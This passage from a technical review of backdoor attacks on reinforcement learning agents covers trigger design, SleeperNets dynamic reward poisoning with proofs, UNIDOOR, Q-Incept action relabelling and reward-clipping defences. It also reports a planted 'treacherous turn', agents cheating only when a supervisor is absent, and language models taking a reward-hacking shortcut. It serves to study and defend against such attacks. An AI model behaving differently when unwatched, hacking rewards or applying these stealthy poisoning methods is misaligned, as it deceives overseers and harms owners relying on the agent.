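Lava earns 0 under the original reward $R$, so it would still earn 0 under this formula. The goal would earn $0.9\,t/T$, which grows the longer the agent takes to get there, so an agent trained this way would delay and then go to the goal. However, the text states that lava earns the reward and the goal does not. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the TrojAI programme, states the same, even though it reprints the formula. The results also support the text, because the backdoored agents earned an average of 0.94 to 0.95 with the trigger present, and the printed formula always gives less than 0.9.

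Randomized LavaWorld scatters ten lava squares over the grid. The main trigger is five of these squares arranged in a cross, and the agent earns the altered reward only for entering one of those five. According to Reese and colleagues, the altered reward applies until the end of the episode, even if the agent looks away.

In Colorful Memory, the agent sees an object in a room, walks down a corridor and must choose the matching object at the end. The trigger is a particular sequence of wall colours, and the altered reward is for choosing the wrong object. The agent can't see the trigger and both objects at once, so it needs a recurrent network to remember what it has seen.

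Modified Safety Gymnasium simulates a small three-wheeled car that has to reach a green circle and avoid a red one, while blue-green cubes wander around. The trigger is two cubes holding fixed positions relative to the car, such as one on each side. Touching green ends the episode with a large reward, and touching red ends it with a large penalty. The car also receives smaller payments for progress at each step. Writing $\Delta_{\text{green}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{red}}$ for how much closer the car's current velocity will bring it to each circle in the next step, the normal payment is

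$$R = \Delta_{\text{green}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\alpha\,\Delta_{\text{red}},$$

where $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 1 as the car nears the red circle. Under the trigger, the attacker swaps the two circles throughout. The car therefore gets step-by-step guidance towards the hazard, just as it normally does towards the goal.

The table gives the results for backdoored agents. Clean success is how often they completed the real task when the trigger was absent. The last column counts the training runs in which the agent performed the planted behaviour at least 95% of the time.

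| Environment | Planted behaviour | Clean success | Attack success rate | Runs that learned the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LavaWorld | Enter lava | 98–99% | 98% | 242 of 450 (54%) |
| Randomized LavaWorld | Enter the lava cross | 100% | 93% | 99 of 741 (13%) |
| Colorful Memory | Choose the wrong object | 100% | 100% | 242 of 360 (67%) |
| Modified Safety Gymnasium | Drive to the red circle | 98% | 98% | 239 of 240 (99.6%) |

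The success rates overstate the attack's effectiveness, because in the three grid worlds they cover only agents that had already done well. In LavaWorld, for instance, training stopped once an agent passed 98% on the real task and 95% on the planted one. The Colorful Memory figures come from 24 backdoored agents chosen for perfect scores. Only the car results include every agent trained for that comparison. The last column covers a larger set of runs, including some with other triggers.

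An attacker who trains the agent privately can discard the failures and publish a success, so a 13% success rate only means more training runs. That rate would be a serious obstacle for someone who tampers with another person's training run and gets one attempt.

When unpoisoned agents met the trigger, they chose the wrong object in Colorful Memory 2 to 5% of the time and drove to the red circle 3 to 4% of the time, so the altered reward clearly caused the behaviour in those two tasks. Ashcraft and colleagues give no such figure for LavaWorld. It would be useful because the trigger there garbles the whole observation and might send an unpoisoned agent into the lava too.

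In Randomized LavaWorld, the unpoisoned agents scored 23 to 25% on the planted task, even though they otherwise never touched lava. An agent that reached the goal without ever seeing the cross counted as correct, which probably explains these scores. If the backdoored agents failed to see the cross equally often, they entered it in about 91% of the episodes where they did see it.

The backdoor did not usually stop agents from learning their real task. In LavaWorld, 93% of the poisoned runs reached 95% success, about the same as the unpoisoned runs. In Colorful Memory, the poisoned runs did better, 86% against 50%, perhaps because they trained for longer. But in Randomized LavaWorld, every unpoisoned run learned the task, while only 84% of the poisoned runs did.

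### Triggers that occur naturally

The LavaWorld trigger works only if the attacker can change the numbers passing from the agent's sensor to its network. The other three triggers are in-distribution, so an attacker could set them off by, for example, painting a wall or driving two vehicles alongside the car. This is why Ashcraft and colleagues consider in-distribution triggers the greater threat.

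The same property makes these triggers harder to plant. A garbled observation looks like nothing else the agent sees, but a cross of lava looks much like any other cluster of lava. The agent has to learn to walk into lava when it forms a cross and avoid it otherwise. In Colorful Memory, agents often chose the wrong object when the trigger was absent, especially if the wall colours resembled it. To correct this, the experimenters made half of the clean copies near misses, which differed from the trigger pattern by a few squares and kept the normal reward.

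An agent can also finish an episode without noticing the trigger and so learn nothing about it. In Randomized LavaWorld, the experimenters therefore placed the cross in or near the agent's view. They also started the agents on a smaller, clean grid with fewer hazards before introducing the trigger.

A natural trigger must also be rare, or the owner will see the misbehaviour during testing. With six possible colours, the nine wall squares in Colorful Memory's main trigger can form $6^9 = 10{,}077{,}696$ patterns, so an accidental match is very unlikely. Three squares can form only 216 patterns, so an owner who ran 100 test episodes would have about a 37% chance of seeing a three-square trigger at least once.

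The convergence figures are weaker evidence that natural triggers are harder to learn. The rate was 13% in Randomized LavaWorld and 54% in LavaWorld, but the randomized map is also more complicated. The 95% threshold also affects the result, since even the selected agents in Randomized LavaWorld averaged only 93%. The car learned its natural trigger almost every time, though that trigger may be easy to learn because two cubes in fixed positions produce nearly constant readings in the same parts of the sensor data. Ashcraft and colleagues also concede that cubes wandering at random would almost never hold formation for long, so the trigger might not count as natural for an agent with memory. A fairer test would use both kinds of trigger in the same environment with the same planted behaviour.

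### Trying to get the behaviour without planting it

In all of these experiments, someone deliberately rewarded the misbehaviour. In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a case where nobody does, the "treacherous turn", in which an AI system cooperates while it is weak and pursues its own aims once people can no longer stop it. Ashcraft, Karra and colleagues looked for a simple version of this in *Investigating the Treacherous Turn in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

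The environment is a small grid world based on a Zelda video game. The agent's reward comes from hearts, which it gets by delivering coins to a shopkeeper who guards a heart-making machine. Halfway through each episode, the agent receives a bow that never misses. It can then kill the shopkeeper and run the machine itself, which earns more reward. Trying this earlier risks a heavy penalty.

Michaël Trazzi, who wrote the original environment, had already produced the turn with tabular Q-learning, which stores a separate value for every state and action. But that agent had memorised one sequence of moves and failed if it started from a different square. Ashcraft and colleagues randomised the positions, made the turn more profitable and trained neural networks with PPO. None learned the turn. Once an agent could deliver coins, it stopped exploring and never discovered the better option.

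The team then planted the behaviour, with the bow as the trigger. In four copies of the environment, the agent never had the bow and earned rewards only for delivering coins. In four others, it had the bow from the start and earned rewards only for killing the shopkeeper and using the machine. This removed the exploration problem, because the agent no longer had to give up a working strategy to find a better one.

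The resulting agent behaved as intended in 100% of episodes both with and without the bow. When it received the bow partway through, it switched correctly in 88% of episodes. A second version, which started only from positions where the machine earned more than the coins, switched correctly in 75%. Neither had trained on switching in the middle of an episode, which may explain the drop.

Ashcraft and colleagues argue that the planted behaviour looks the same as a true treacherous turn, except that they trained it in explicitly, whereas a true turn would emerge from a complex environment or a badly specified goal. They failed to produce a true turn, but this is limited evidence that one can't happen, since they used small environments and the failure seems to reflect poor exploration.

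The distinction is less clear in their other test case, the Absent Supervisor environment, where the agent can take a short cut to its goal and loses reward for it only if a supervisor is present. The team gave each episode a 50% chance of having a supervisor, and the agents learned to take the short cut only when the supervisor was absent, with 100% accuracy. They classed this as a planted backdoor because the supervisor's random presence produces a mix of clean and triggered episodes.

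But the 50% chance was part of the original environment in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), which was designed to show what happens when a reward leaves out something the designer cares about. The agents in that paper also learned to cheat when the supervisor was absent. No attacker had altered the reward, so by the definition used here this is reward hacking, though the misbehaviour still depended on a signal. Unlike the AI in Bostrom's scenario, which waits strategically before misbehaving, the agent experienced both situations throughout training and learned which behaviour brought the most reward in each.

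More capable agents do not necessarily make the same distinction. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave a text version of the environment to four language models from 2025 without explaining the rules. The models preferred the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there.

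## Why do fixed rewards fail in some tasks, and what changes when they adapt to the agent's expected return?

An attacker who fixes the bonus in advance may set it too low or too high. If the bonus is too small to make up for the future reward at stake, the agent ignores the trigger. If it is too large, the agent may pursue bonuses instead of its intended task. Rathbun and colleagues built a small artificial task to demonstrate each failure. They then proposed SleeperNets, an attack that adjusts the altered reward to match the future reward the agent stands to lose.

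### A task where the agent refuses to obey

The agent begins in a state called Start, with the trigger showing. The target action earns the bonus $c$ and leads to no further reward. The alternative, $a_1$, incurs the penalty $-c$ but takes the agent to a state called Survive, where it earns $c$ at every later step. The two actions are worth

$$Q(\delta(\text{Start}), a^{+}) = c, \qquad Q(\delta(\text{Start}), a_1) = -c + \gamma c + \gamma^{2} c + \dots = -c + \frac{\gamma c}{1-\gamma}.$$

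Disobeying is better whenever $\gamma$ is above 2/3. (The printed proof gives 1/2 because it doesn't discount the first of the later rewards, but the argument works either way.) With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $c = 1$, obeying has a return of 1 and disobeying has a return of 98. With $c = 10$, the returns are 10 and 980, so raising $c$ doesn't help.

It doesn't help partly because the task is tailor-made, with a reward for surviving that grows along with the bonus. Suppose instead that Survive pays a natural reward of 1 per step. Suppose also that the trigger appears on a share $\beta$ of the later steps, where the agent obeys, survives and collects $c$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the agent should obey at Start if

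$$2c > 99\,\big[\beta c + (1-\beta)\big].$$

At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, any $c$ above about 65 works. At rates above roughly 2%, no constant works, because a surviving agent meets the trigger so often that later bonuses make up for refusing the first one. An attacker who knows the task and poisons rarely can therefore still find a working constant here, though it is about 65 times the natural reward. The proof only rules out a constant that works in every task.

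### A task where the bonus spoils normal behaviour

Such a large constant can cause a different problem. In the other artificial task, the agent chooses between a fast path to the finish, with one intermediate state, and a slow path, with two. The agent receives a reward of $c$ at the finish and normally receives nothing at the intermediate states. No trigger is present when the agent chooses. An agent trained without poisoning takes the fast path because later rewards are discounted.

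During poisoned training, each state on the way has a probability $\beta$ of carrying the trigger, and an obedient agent then collects a bonus of $c$ there. The slow path offers one more chance of a bonus:

$$Q(\text{Start}, \text{slow}) = \gamma\beta c + \gamma^{2}\beta c + \gamma^{3}c, \qquad Q(\text{Start}, \text{fast}) = \gamma\beta c + \gamma^{2}c.$$

The slow path has a higher return than the fast path if $\gamma > 1 - \beta$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $c = 1$ and the trigger on 5% of steps, the slow path returns 1.069 and the fast path 1.030. The agent therefore learns to take the slow path, and it keeps doing so after training, when there are no bonuses and the trigger is absent.

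A rate of 5% is much higher than most attackers use. At 0.5%, the fast path is better again, at 0.985 against 0.980 for the detour. But the example also sets the bonus equal to the reward for finishing, and real attackers often need a larger one. If the reward for finishing is $r$, the detour is worthwhile when $\beta c > (1-\gamma)\,r$. A bonus ten times the size of the finishing reward therefore makes the agent take the detour once the trigger appears on more than 0.1% of steps. So a constant large enough to make the agent obey the trigger in one task can ruin its normal behaviour in another.

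### A reward that cancels the future

Dynamic reward poisoning removes both problems by subtracting the future from the agent's calculation. Let $V$ be the agent's expected return, under its current policy, in the poisoned version of the task. For a triggered state $s'$, let $\delta^{-1}(s')$ be the same state without the trigger. The agent's reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and arriving in $s'$ becomes

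$$R'(s,a,s') = \begin{cases} R(s,a,s') & \text{if } s \text{ and } s' \text{ are both clean} \\ R(s,a,\delta^{-1}(s')) - \gamma V(s') + \gamma V(\delta^{-1}(s')) & \text{if only } s' \text{ is triggered} \\ \mathbb{1}[a = a^{+}] - \gamma V(s') & \text{if } s \text{ is triggered.} \end{cases}$$

The bottom line of the formula trains the agent to take the target action. The term $\mathbb{1}[a = a^{+}]$ is 1 for the target action and 0 for any other. The attacker then subtracts the discounted value of the next state, which is the future return the agent would otherwise expect from its choice.

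The effect appears in the earlier example, where the target action ends the game and the alternative leads to a state worth 5, with $\gamma = 0.99$.

| | Target action | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the next state | 0 | 5 |
| Static reward, $c = 1$ | 1 | −1 |
| Total worth with static reward | 1 | 3.95 |
| Dynamic reward | 1 | 0 − 4.95 = −4.95 |
| Total worth with dynamic reward | 1 | −4.95 + 4.95 = 0 |

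The attacker has effectively penalised the agent by 4.95 for staying alive. If the target action led to a state worth 4 instead of ending the game, its altered reward would be $1 - 3.96 = -2.96$, and its total worth would still be 1. The agent can therefore learn to take the target action even when the immediate reward for it is negative.

The middle line of the formula protects normal behaviour. Suppose the agent currently obeys the trigger 20% of the time, so the triggered state is worth 0.2 to it, while the same state without the trigger is worth 4.95. An action taken just before the trigger would look far worse than it is, because its discounted future return would be 0.20 instead of 4.90. The attacker adds the difference, 4.70, to the reward for that action. This restores the total to 4.90, so the agent has no reason to seek out or avoid the trigger.

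### Why the terms cancel

Rathbun and colleagues prove two lemmas about this reward. Lemma 1 states that, for any policy $\pi$, the value of a triggered state equals the probability of the target action there. Write $T'$ for the chances of reaching each next state in the poisoned task. By the definition of value,

$$V(\delta(s)) = \sum_{a} \pi(a \mid \delta(s)) \sum_{s'} T'(\delta(s),a,s')\,\big[\mathbb{1}[a=a^{+}] - \gamma V(s') + \gamma V(s')\big] = \pi(a^{+} \mid \delta(s)).$$

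The negative term comes from the altered reward and the positive one from the agent's ordinary accounting of the future.

Every clean state has the same value in the poisoned task as in the original, under any policy (Lemma 2). From a clean state, the agent moves to another clean state with probability $1-\beta$ and to a triggered one with probability $\beta$. The correction makes arriving in the triggered state worth as much as the clean arrival it replaced, so $\beta$ drops out and the original equation for the state's value remains. If the values in the two tasks differed, the gap at each clean state would equal $\gamma$ times an average of the gaps across clean states, which is impossible for nonzero gaps when $\gamma$ is below 1. For tasks with a fixed number of steps, the proof works backwards from the last step.

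By Theorem 1, a policy is optimal in all triggered states if and only if it always takes the target action there, because a probability can't exceed 1. By Theorem 2, a policy is optimal in the clean states of the poisoned task if and only if it is optimal in the original task, because the values used to rank policies are the same in both tasks. An agent that learns the poisoned task perfectly therefore always takes the target action in triggered states and still acts optimally in the original task, which keeps the attack stealthy.

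The result also explains how the backdoor can keep strengthening as the agent improves. In a triggered state, the advantage of the target action is $1 - \pi(a^{+} \mid \delta(s))$, and that of every other action is $-\pi(a^{+} \mid \delta(s))$. If the agent takes the target action 20% of the time, these advantages are 0.8 and −0.2, whether it is a beginner with nothing to lose or an expert that would give up a winning position. A static reward would give the expert a much weaker incentive to take the target action.

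### From exact values to finished episodes

The proofs assume that triggered states never occur naturally, that the attacker knows the value of every state exactly, and that the trigger function is invertible, meaning that two different states never look identical once the trigger is added. A patch that covered the only pixels distinguishing two states would violate this last assumption.

The rule about natural triggers can bend in practice if such states are rare in normal training. Invertibility matters little too, because the attacker sees the clean state before adding the trigger and never has to reconstruct it. But nobody knows the exact values, which also change as the agent learns. SleeperNets estimates them by waiting for an episode to finish and adding up the discounted rewards that the agent received from each step onwards:

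$$\hat{V}(s_t) = \sum_{i=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,i-t} r_i .$$

For the robot three steps from the door, this estimate is 0.81 if the robot reached the door in that episode and 0 if it fell down the stairs. The true value was 0.648. A single estimate can be badly wrong, but the errors average out over many episodes. The attacker needs outer-loop access because the sum can't be computed until the episode ends.

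SleeperNets picks a random share of the recorded steps, adds the trigger to each and replaces the reward with

$$r_t \leftarrow \pm c - \alpha\gamma\hat{V}(s_{t+1}),$$

where the sign is positive for the target action. The constant $c$ replaces the 1 and 0 of the theory, and $\alpha$ sets how much of the future to subtract. At $\alpha = 1$ the attacker subtracts all of it, and at $\alpha = 0$ the triggered step gets an ordinary static reward. The attacker also corrects the reward of the step before.

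The printed algorithm seems to contain a small error in that correction. It subtracts $\gamma$ times the altered reward, but according to the theory it should subtract $\gamma$ times the triggered state's whole value. The preceding action is therefore credited with an extra $\gamma^{2}\hat{V}(s_{t+1})$. If the experiments used this version, the error probably had little effect, because the attacker altered at most one step in 200 in the main comparison.

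### Results in six tasks

Rathbun and colleagues tested the attack on PPO agents in six tasks, including Safety Car, in which a simulated vehicle uses distance sensors to steer around obstacles. They compared it with two attacks that use static rewards. TrojDRL-W is the weak version of the 2019 attack, and BadRL-M poisons only the states where the target action should do the most damage. All figures below are averages over three training runs, and clean return is a percentage of an unpoisoned agent's return, capped at 100.

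| Task | SleeperNets: success | SleeperNets: clean return | TrojDRL-W: success | TrojDRL-W: clean return | BadRL-M: success | BadRL-M: clean return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway Merge | 100% | 99.0% | 57.2% | 91.4% | 0.2% | 100% |
| Safety Car | 100% | 96.5% | 86.7% | 81.3% | 70.6% | 83.6% |
| Bitcoin trading | 100% | 100% | 97.5% | 100% | 38.8% | 100% |
| Car Racing | 100% | 97.0% | 73.0% | 26.6% | 44.1% | 98.1% |
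| Breakout | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | 97.7% | 99.3% | 84.4% |
| Q*bert | 100% | 100% | 98.4% | 100% | 47.2% | 100% |

SleeperNets reached a 100% attack success rate in every task and kept at least 96.5% of the normal return. The difference in stealth was largest in Car Racing. BadRL-M failed in Highway Merge because few states met its standard for damage, so it poisoned almost nothing.

SleeperNets also needed to poison very little data. All three attacks skipped the poisoning whenever the agent already obeyed the trigger every time, and agents usually reached that point early under SleeperNets. Its poisoning rate fell to 0.001% in Breakout and 0.0006% in bitcoin trading.

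The comparison somewhat favours SleeperNets because the table contains each attack's best result, and the experimenters generally tried six combinations of $c$ and $\alpha$ per task for SleeperNets but only two values of $c$ for the baselines. Some SleeperNets combinations failed. In bitcoin trading with the smaller $c$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the average success rate was 66.7% with a standard deviation of 57.7 points, which is what two perfect runs and one complete failure would produce. The clean returns are also noisy, with a standard deviation of 25 points in Safety Car. But the gaps in Highway Merge and Car Racing are too large for these problems to explain.

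### How much of this comes from the dynamic reward?

SleeperNets differs from the static attack in both when it acts and what reward it inserts. Setting $\alpha$ to 0 helps separate these two differences, because the attacker then inserts the same $\pm c$ as the static attack, but after the episode. The table gives attack success rates.

| Task and constant | TrojDRL-W | SleeperNets, $\alpha = 0$ | SleeperNets, $\alpha = 0.5$ | SleeperNets, $\alpha = 1$ |
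|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway Merge, $c = 10$ | 4% | 84% | 78% | 99% |
| Safety Car, $c = 1$ | 87% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Q*bert, $c = 1$ | 88% | 76% | 100% | 100% |
| Car Racing, $c = 5$ | 18% | 23% | 29% | 97% |
| Car Racing, $c = 10$ | 73% | 22% | 74% | 100% |

In Highway Merge, SleeperNets achieved most of its improvement over the static attack without the value term. With $\alpha = 0$ and $c = 20$, it succeeded 98.9% of the time, against 11.4% for the static attack with the same constant. The headline success rate of 100% also seems to come from runs with $\alpha = 0$ and a larger $c$, because the best result with the value term was 99.3%.

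One likely reason is that the two attackers collect different actions. An inner-loop attacker shows the trigger before the agent acts, so an agent that has stopped trying the target action in triggered states never discovers the bonus. An outer-loop attacker adds the trigger to steps where the agent was acting normally, and normal behaviour in Highway Merge may still include occasional moves to the right. Those moves would supply examples of the target action however the agent responds to the trigger.

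Car Racing gives the clearest evidence for the dynamic reward. The attack almost always succeeded with the value term, but less than a quarter of the time without it, whether the constant was 5 or 10. A wrong turn easily makes the car spin out, so obeying the trigger probably loses more future reward than either constant can offset. Outer-loop access alone kept the clean return at 98% with $\alpha = 0$ and $c = 10$, but the agent mostly ignored the trigger.

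The test doesn't completely isolate timing, because the attacker still corrects the reward of the preceding step when $\alpha$ is 0. A cleaner experiment would also switch off that correction.

The poisoning rate matters as well. At 0.1% of steps in Highway Merge, SleeperNets with $\alpha = 0$ succeeded only 1% of the time, but at 0.25% it succeeded 95% of the time. The static attack needed 2.5% to pass 90%, and its clean return had dropped to 89% by then. (These static figures follow the paper's text, since the labels of the two baselines appear to be swapped in its table.)

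### Side effects on normal behaviour

In Highway Merge, raising the poisoning rate to 5% cut the average clean return under SleeperNets to 77%, with a standard deviation of 36 points, although Theorem 2 implies that the rate shouldn't affect clean return. That test used $\alpha = 0$, which departs from the theory, but the proofs are also limited more generally because they treat each state's value separately. A neural network uses the same parameters for clean and triggered states, so learning about one can disturb the other.

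Poisoning also makes training less steady. *Angel or Demon* compares poisoned and ordinary training on nine control tasks, using four attacks, including SleeperNets. It tracks the range between the highest and lowest values of several properties of the network. Under attack, this range roughly doubled for the size of the network's weights and grew by 635% for sharpness, which measures how steeply the training error rises when the weights change slightly.

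Stealth can also depend on how the owner builds the agent. Layer normalisation, a common technique that rescales the signals inside a network, made almost no difference to normal performance in ordinary training. But in agents poisoned from the start of training, it reduced normal performance by more than 30% in Acrobot and in MountainCar, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. Both tasks give the agent little feedback before it succeeds. An attacker who tuned a backdoor on an agent without layer normalisation could therefore attract attention by making an agent with it perform noticeably worse.

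These effects need not be visible in the finished agent. Ma and colleagues recorded 10,000 steps from a normal agent and from a backdoored one with no trigger present. The two visited nearly the same states in nearly the same proportions, which is stronger evidence of stealth than a matching score. The backdoored agent was trained under UNIDOOR, an attack that monitors the clean score during training and changes its rewards when that score drops.

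### Adjusting one constant during training

In triggered states, UNIDOOR gives a reward of $+r$ for the target action and $-r$ for any other, and it changes $r$ as training proceeds. It does not estimate the value of each state, so at any given moment $r$ is the same in every triggered state. This makes it adaptive but not dynamic in the sense used here.

The attacker keeps running averages of the agent's normal score and its obedience, and compares each with a schedule. Obedience should reach 97% of its maximum halfway through training, and normal performance should reach 97% three-quarters of the way through. While the agent is doing well at its task but obeying too little, the attacker raises $r$ in small steps. Once obedience has levelled off, the attacker runs a binary search for $r$ within the same training run. If normal performance is low and falling, the current $r$ becomes the new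 upper limit. If obedience is low and falling, it becomes the new lower limit. The next $r$ is the midpoint of the new range.

Across the 13 combinations of task and algorithm described earlier, UNIDOOR averaged 85% attack success and 94% of normal performance, compared with 58% and 91% for the fixed reward of 1. In Lunar Lander, attack success rose from 41% to 91%. In Hopper, normal performance rose from 44% to 82%, while attack success fell from 99.5% to 85%. Some trade-off remains because the adapted reward is still a single number for all states.

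When Ma and colleagues switched off the adjustment, attack success fell from 86% to 40% in the standard control tasks and from 89% to 1% in the robot simulations. The frozen reward was probably too small in the robot simulations, since a fixed reward of 1 had succeeded there at least 95% of the time with a single backdoor. The test therefore doesn't show that fixed rewards generally fail in these simulations.

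UNIDOOR was less effective when it planted several backdoors at once, with an average success rate of 68%. It was also less effective on agents that had already finished training. For Bipedal Walker, a simulated two-legged robot, success fell from 89% to 33%. Ma and colleagues suggest that networks become harder to change as training progresses.

UNIDOOR excludes SleeperNets from its comparison on the grounds that earlier adaptive schemes still need expert knowledge and adjustment for each task. That is partly fair, since SleeperNets needed the right $\alpha$ in Car Racing. But UNIDOOR also has its own settings, including the schedule and the limits it uses to normalise scores, and it relies on overriding actions when controls are continuous. A direct comparison on the same tasks would be better evidence than either paper's claim to be universal.

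### Making the changes smaller

The rewards that SleeperNets inserts can grow without limit because they have to match whatever the agent stands to lose. Rathbun and colleagues call this the attack's main limitation, since an owner who scans for unusual rewards might notice them.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Vulnerabilities in RL*, treat small changes as the goal. Their attacker alters only the recorded rewards and uses a rare natural state as the trigger, such as a particular angle of a robot's head. The attacker first decides what the agent should do everywhere, which is to act normally in clean states and badly in triggered ones. A separate network then learns the smallest reward changes $\Delta$ that make this policy best by a chosen margin $\epsilon$:

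$$\min \sum_{s,a} \Delta(s,a)^{2} \quad \text{subject to} \quad Q(s,\pi^{\dagger}(s)) \ge Q(s,a) + \epsilon \;\text{ for every other action } a,$$

where $\pi^{\dagger}$ is the attacker's chosen policy. If the agent already values the desired action enough, the attacker changes little. The attacker can also spread small changes over many clean states instead of concentrating them where the trigger appears.

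In CartPole, this reduced the measured size of the changes in triggered states to 1.64, compared with 5.00 for an attack that used the largest and smallest possible rewards. Over all states, the size fell less, from 1.99 to 1.58. Both attacks made the pole fall almost immediately when the trigger was present and did not impair normal play.

The results for walking robots were less consistent. With a margin of $\epsilon = 0.5$, the Hopper agent lost 2% of its clean return and 82% of its triggered return. With the smallest margin tested, 0.01, it lost 23% of its clean return, although a smaller margin should require less tampering. In the two-legged Walker2D, the clean loss ranged from 4% to 26%. The paper's text gives 23.91% as the maximum, but its table contains a loss of 25.57%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the worse results at large margins to unstable training, which doesn't explain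 the poor result at the smallest margin. With five repetitions per setting, chance may explain part of that result.

SpecDRL, the attack introduced in *Toward Subspace-Perturbed Trajectory-Aware Backdoor Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), keeps the outer-loop approach but changes which steps the attacker alters. SleeperNets picks steps at random, while SpecDRL picks the most influential ones, judged by how much reward was still to come and how far off the agent's value estimate was at that step. SpecDRL also hides the trigger in the parts of the input to which the agent is least sensitive. Its dynamic rewards keep the agent's value estimates within a fixed tolerance and limit the total change in return.

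In 12 Atari games, agents reportedly learned the backdoor faster and kept their normal performance, and the attack's success rate was close to 100%. The success rate alone is weak evidence for the new rewards, because a fixed reward of 1 already works almost perfectly in Atari games. A task like Car Racing would be a harder test.

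## Does the attack survive limits on rewards, and is reward tampering needed at all?

SleeperNets and TrojDRL can insert rewards far outside the natural range. In the Atari game Q*bert, where natural rewards range from 0 to 1, Rathbun and colleagues recorded altered rewards as low as −5 and as high as +6. A trainer has two simple ways to handle such values, and many trainers already use one of them for other reasons.

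### Clipping and the range check

Trainers clip rewards to keep learning stable, replacing any reward above a chosen maximum with that maximum and any reward below a chosen minimum with that minimum. In Q*bert, clipping to the natural range would turn a false +6 into 1 and a false −5 into 0. Some trainers instead normalise rewards, rescaling them to a standard size. Dividing every reward by the same number doesn't change which action looks best, so normalising stops the attack only if it also forces the rewards into a fixed range.

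The other method flags any reward outside the range the task can produce, meaning any $r_t$ with $r_t < L$ or $r_t > U$, where $L$ is the lowest natural reward and $U$ the highest. It never flags a genuine reward, and it needs almost no computation. In Q*bert it would catch even the modest penalty of −1 that TrojDRL used in 2019.

An attacker who wants to get past both measures has to keep every altered reward between $L$ and $U$. The gap between the bonus and the penalty, $2c$ in the earlier condition for obeying a one-step trigger, can then be no larger than $U - L$. The agent will obey only if

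$$U - L > \gamma\,\big[\,V(s'_{a}) - V(s'_{+})\,\big],$$

where the right-hand side is again the future reward that obeying gives up. The attacker can no longer raise the left-hand side. Target actions that do little damage can still satisfy it, but very harmful ones can't.

### A task where no permitted reward is large enough

Rathbun and colleagues illustrate the problem with a task with only one decision. From a state called Start, the correct action leads to a state called Prosper, where the agent earns 1 at every later step. The target action ends the episode with a reward of 0. All natural rewards lie between 0 and 1.

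With $\gamma = 0.9$, the honest action is worth $0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots = 0.9/(1 - 0.9) = 9$. Suppose the trigger is present at Start. The attacker can at most give a reward of 1 for the target action and 0 for the honest one, so the target action is worth 1 and the honest action is still worth 9.

Static reward poisoning would need a bonus and penalty above 4.5 to succeed here, but clipping reduces these to 1 and 0. Dynamic reward poisoning, which cancels the agent's future return, would give the honest action a reward of −9, which clipping raises to 0. With $\gamma = 0.99$ the honest action is worth 99, and the required rewards grow without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

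Forcing the agent to take the target action doesn't help either, because the extra examples only confirm that the action is worth 1.

Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, had found a related limit for attacks without a trigger, where the attacker wants to impose a whole policy. In their counterexample, the agent acts twice and the attacker wants it to stay in its current state, which earns 0.25 each time. The agent could instead move to a second state and earn 0.6 with its next action. Even if the attacker cuts the reward for the move itself to 0, moving still earns more in total (0.6) than staying (0.5).

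That proof depends on the attacker being allowed to interfere only when the agent disobeys. Without this restriction, the attacker could succeed by raising the reward for staying to 1. The example with Start and Prosper is stronger in this respect, because the attacker already gives the target action the highest reward allowed.

Rangi and colleagues also showed that an attacker who can alter both rewards and actions always succeeds against a broad class of efficient learning algorithms. Whenever the agent picks an action the attacker doesn't want, the attacker secretly executes the desired one and reports a reward of 0, which the agent attributes to its own choice. Rathbun and colleagues' 2025 attack on triggered states also alters both rewards and actions, but it changes what happens when the agent picks the desired action.

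### Giving the target action someone else's results

Rathbun and colleagues call their method adversarial inception. After an episode ends, the attacker finds a step where the agent's action turned out well, adds the trigger to the stored observation and replaces the stored action with the target action. The agent then learns from a record in which the target action led to a good outcome.

Suppose the robot goes forward on a clean image and later reaches the door. The attacker adds the yellow square to the stored image and changes "forward" to "left". Everything that follows in the record is genuine, including the reward at the door. The robot learns that when it sees the square, going left leads to the door. When someone later shows it the square, it goes left and falls down the stairs.

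In the task with Start and Prosper, the altered record shows the target action leading to Prosper, so that action is credited with the honest action's future return of 9. The attacker can also add a reward of 1 without leaving the natural range. The table separates these two changes.

| Attack, with rewards kept between 0 and 1 | Worth of target action | Worth of honest action |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 9 |
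| Altered reward (static or dynamic) | 1 | 9 |
| Altered reward and forced action | 1 | 9 |
| Altered record of the action, natural rewards | 9 | 9 |
| Altered record of the action and altered reward | 10 | 9 |

Changing the recorded action closes the whole gap of 9, and the altered reward only breaks the tie. That tie-breaker is unavailable in CartPole, where every step earns 1 and the attacker has no room to change the reward. By the same calculation, the target action there would be only as good as the best honest action, so the agent would have no reason to prefer it.

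The theory published by Rathbun and colleagues covers a version of the task in which, whenever the agent takes the target action in a triggered state, the environment responds as if the agent had taken the best action. They prove that the target action is then optimal in every triggered state, and that a policy is optimal in clean states exactly when it is optimal in the original task. The proof requires the attacker to know the best action in every state, so a real attacker would have to estimate it.

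The practical attack, Q-Incept, trains its own Q-network on the agent's clean experience. It uses this network to estimate how good each recorded action was, and is more likely to poison the steps at either extreme. If the action was good, the attacker changes it to the target action and inserts the highest reward seen so far. If the action was bad and wasn't the target action, the attacker leaves it unchanged and inserts the lowest reward seen so far. The agent therefore sees good results after obeying the trigger and bad results after ignoring it. As in SleeperNets, the attacker also corrects the reward of the preceding step, but within the same limits.

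The extra network slows training. On a desktop computer running Q*bert, training ran at 730 steps per second under Q-Incept and 1,038 under SleeperNets.

### Seven tasks with bounded rewards

Rathbun and colleagues compared the three attacks while limiting each one to rewards within the range observed so far. The table shows average attack success rates over five training runs, at the higher of the two poisoning rates in the main comparison. In the CAGE-2 simulation, the agent defends a computer network, and the target action is to do nothing.

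| Task | Target action | Poisoning rate | Q-Incept | SleeperNets | TrojDRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Do nothing | 0.1% | 100% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Safety Car | Accelerate | 0.1% | 100% | 87.0% | 54.0% |
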